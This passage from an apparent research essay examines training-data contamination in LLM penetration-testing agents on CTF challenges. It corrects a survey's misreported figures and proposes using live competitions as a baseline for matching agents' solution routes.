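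The instruction also may not reliably switch off recall. The researchers meant it to leave ordinary security knowledge available, but a model could easily treat "pre-trained knowledge" as including that too. A model also has no reliable way to tell whether an idea came from a write-up of this challenge or from write-ups of others. The lost solves may therefore include some in which the agent avoided a legitimate technique, and the remaining 35 may include some in which it followed a remembered route without detecting that it was remembered.

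Comparing routes could help show whether the instruction mainly suppressed recall or made the agent more cautious in general. If it mainly suppressed recall, the agent's remaining solves should include fewer documented routes where it had a free choice. If it made the agent more cautious, the mix of routes might hardly change. Lee and colleagues report only the number of solves.

A later paper, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), misreports these experiments in a way that makes the evidence for contamination look much stronger. It says that the comparison with live competitions identified 71 "memorization events", in which agents retrieved flags from training data, and that success fell by 29% once these were removed. A figure caption in the survey gives the fall as 29 percentage points.

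The agent with web search made the 71 attempts, finding its answers online. The 29% came from the agent without web search, after the researchers changed its prompt. Nobody removed the 71 attempts and recalculated the success rate, and neither number came from the live competitions. The success rate also could not have fallen by 29 percentage points, because the agent initially solved only 13.6% of the challenges. Anyone who cites the July 2026 survey for the size of the contamination effect will repeat the mistake.

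### Live challenges as a baseline for routes

Route matching needs a baseline for how often agents take a documented route without having memorized it, and live competitions could provide one. An analyst could keep the agents' traces from an event, wait for competitors to publish their write-ups, and compare the routes. Any match would have to come from forced steps, general knowledge or good judgement, because the write-ups didn't exist when the agent ran.

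Suppose an agent solves 40 live challenges and its route matches a later write-up on 30 of them. The estimated chance of a match without recall is 75% (95% interval 59% to 87%). A match on an old challenge of the same kind would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most $1/0.75\approx 1.3$, enough to raise a 2% prior for recall to about 2.6%. Counting only the free choices would make the test more informative.

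CTFusion's existing runs would give a small sample. The success rates work out to 66 solves across all six combinations of model and agent program, often of the same challenges. Two-day competitions also leave little time for the repeated runs that a route distribution requires. To allow more runs, an evaluator could save a copy of each challenge and keep testing the same model on it offline. The model's training data would still predate the write-ups, and the model couldn't look them up without web access.

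As newer models appear, the evaluator could compare a model trained before the write-ups came out with one trained after, using the same saved challenges so that difficulty is no longer a confound. The newer model would probably be more skilled, though, and its skill could also change which routes it takes. To separate the effect of skill from that of contamination, the evaluator would have to run both models on challenges that are still unpublished and check whether the newer model's routes are also closer to those in the write-ups that come out later.
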